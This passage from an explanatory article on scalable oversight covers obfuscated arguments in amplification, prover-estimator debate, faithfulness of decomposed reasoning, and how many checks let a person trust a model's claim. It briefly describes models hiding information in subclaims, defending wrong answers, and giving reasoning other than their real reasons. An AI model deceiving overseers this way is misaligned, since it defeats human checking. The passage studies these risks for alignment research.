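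H could instead have asked for a primality test and received the right answer. The two trees look alike from the top, because in both H received confident replies and combined them sensibly. Barnes wrote in reply to a reader that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in amplification is a decomposition containing questions the model can't answer, and that people can't always distinguish it from a good decomposition without unpacking the entire tree.

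This can happen without any dishonesty. H may choose the bad decomposition because it is the obvious one. Voting among copies wouldn't help, since copies of the same model would all give the same plausible reply.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In the 2023 discussion of OpenAI's Superalignment team, Christiano thought it unlikely that debate or amplification would scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, and called obfuscated arguments a big part of the obstacle. But he saw little sign yet that they were a practical problem for aligning modestly superhuman systems. Leike didn't understand why obfuscated arguments had changed so many people's minds, since he had never seen good reason to believe that these methods would scale indefinitely. Both views are compatible with the physics experiments, which showed that people can construct such arguments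 but didn't measure how often a trained model would.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving, Georgios Piliouras and others, changes the rules of debate so that the opponent never has to find the mistake. Alice, the prover, splits the problem into parts, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true.

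Alice begins by answering the question yes or no, and Bob gives his probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has five steps:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She splits the claim into a fixed number of subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. A program draws answers to the subclaims at random, using Bob's probabilities, and works out what they imply for the current claim. If the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses it. Bob's payoff is always the opposite of hers.
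5. Alice chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, a human judgment replaces the random draw. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if her answer matches one drawn from Bob's first probability.

Suppose Alice dishonestly claims that 10,403 is prime, and splits the 100 possible factors into four ranges of 25. Bob knows from the test that the number isn't prime, so he gives her claim a probability of zero. He doesn't know which range contains the factor, so he says that exactly one of her four subclaims is false and gives each a 75% chance of being true. These figures are consistent with his first answer, so Alice gains nothing from the comparison.

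She now has to pick a range. If she can't find the factor either, a bet that 75% is too low wins 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 the fourth time. If a person checked the range at once, her average gain would be

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.

Betting that 75% is too high does no better. Under the older rules, Bob would have had to choose the range himself, and he would have missed the false range three times out of four.

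Bob can also be the dishonest one. Suppose Alice's claim and all four of her subclaims are true, but Bob gives the claim only a 20% chance. He can stay consistent by giving each subclaim an 80% chance and saying that at most one is false. His error on each subclaim is then 20 percentage points, compared with 80 on the original claim, and another round like this would reduce it to 5. Alice can keep betting that his probabilities are too low, but she wins less each round. The rules therefore multiply the stakes by a number ρ in each round.

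The right size for ρ depends on how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. A decomposition is ρ-stable if the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong. If all four subclaims are necessary, ρ is 4. Suppose instead that a claim rests on a majority of 12 studies, 8 of which support it. Overturning 2 of the 8 would remove the majority, so the conclusion can be certain to fail even if each supporting study has only a 25% chance of being wrong. That also makes ρ 4, although there are 12 subclaims.

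The main theorem has two halves, for debates with d rounds after the opening:

- If Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her decomposition is ρ-stable, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, however powerful Bob is.
- Whatever strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob with only moderately more computing power who limits her average reward to about 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions she answers correctly.

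The first half allows a small share of exceptional questions, and the second allows a small error. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, an honest Alice receives an average reward of at least 1/4,096. An Alice who is right half the time can be limited to about half that, so training should tend to favour honesty.

Stability determines whether training could find such a small difference. A useful signal takes on the order of ρᵈ debates, which is about 1,000 for the studies. If all 12 subclaims in each round were necessary, ρ would be 12 and training would need about 250,000 debates, no better than picking subclaims at random. The protocol therefore suits conclusions with overlapping evidence and is of little use for long proofs in which every line matters. The paper suggests leaving those to proof-checking software. If ρ is fixed at a small value, some true arguments will fail, but false ones still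 shouldn't win.

An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects the definition by using each subclaim's own probability instead of its probability given the other subclaims.

The theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him needs the true answers at every step, so nobody can run it. Ordinary training would have to find him some other way. His size may also grow in proportion to 8 to the power q, where q is the number of subclaims in a round. That factor is 4,096 for 4 subclaims and about 69 billion for 12. This is awkward because arguments with overlapping evidence tend to need many subclaims.

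The proof also treats human judgment as the standard of truth in the last round, but the judges in Ought's film experiment often disagreed widely about the same step. The paper's open problems include systematic human error and debaters who hide information in the subclaims. The proof's guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer to a particular one.

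### Whether the stated steps are the real ones

Debate checks whether an argument is sound, but a supervisor might also want to know whether the model used that argument to reach its answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites research showing that a model's step-by-step explanation can leave out factors that biased its answer.

A tree might do better, because the copy at the top sees only the replies to her subquestions and has to use them. Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023). They compared a model that wrote all its reasoning in one text with a model that answered each subquestion in a separate context. To see whether the final answer depended on the stated reasoning, they cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes. By their measures, the stated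 reasoning matched the model's real reasoning much more closely when the contexts were separate, but the answers were somewhat less accurate. Newer models may behave differently.

Researchers call this property faithfulness, but HCH needs a different kind of faithfulness. A model could report every step of its reasoning accurately and still recommend a plan that H would reject after thinking it over. Accurate reports would help H notice this if she could follow them. However, they would show only what passed between the copies, and each copy could still reach her reply for reasons she didn't give.

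### How many checks are enough

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc ask when a person can accept a model's answer without examining how the model reached it. One model defends a claim, and a person chooses which details to check. She accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails or if she runs out of rounds first.

The guarantee requires each check to have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model responds. For example, a conference schedule might have J requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks at least one of them, checking a requirement chosen at random exposes the problem with probability at least 1/J. Given such a probability and a limit on how often the person makes mistakes, the chance of ever accepting a false claim provably stays below a level she sets in advance. This holds for each claim separately,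 unlike the guarantee in the prover-estimator theorem, which is an average.

Each extra check also adds a chance of wrongly rejecting a true claim. Suppose a bad schedule breaks one of ten requirements and the person never overlooks a conflict. To keep the chance of accepting that schedule below 5%, she needs 29 random checks, since 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047. If she or the model wrongly reports a conflict in 1% of the checks on a good schedule, it passes all 29 only 75% of the time. With 100 requirements she would need 299 random checks, so she would do better to go through the whole list once. At the same error rate, a good schedule would pass all 100 of those checks only 37% of the time.

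Small checks are worthwhile when they are much easier to get right than the whole task. In one of the paper's examples, a person has to confirm the product of two tables of numbers (matrices). She can redo the multiplication, or she can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and see whether the results agree. This exposes a wrong product at least half the time, so a wrong product passes five such checks at most once in 32 times. For the same total effort as redoing the multiplication, only the five checks meet the paper's standard. That result depends on the figures Zhang, Foster and Sedoc assumed for how demanding each task is for a person.

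They also ran simulations on two sets of difficult questions, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, with a second language model as the checker. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the checker accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. When they told the first model to defend a wrong answer, the checker usually rejected it. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliably a person would carry out the checks.

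An obfuscated argument meets these conditions but requires too many checks for them to be useful. If one step in a million is false, a person needs about three million random checks to reduce the chance of accepting the argument to 5%. The $100,000 investment question doesn't meet the conditions, because nobody can list the requirements for a good plan or say how likely a given check is to expose a bad one.
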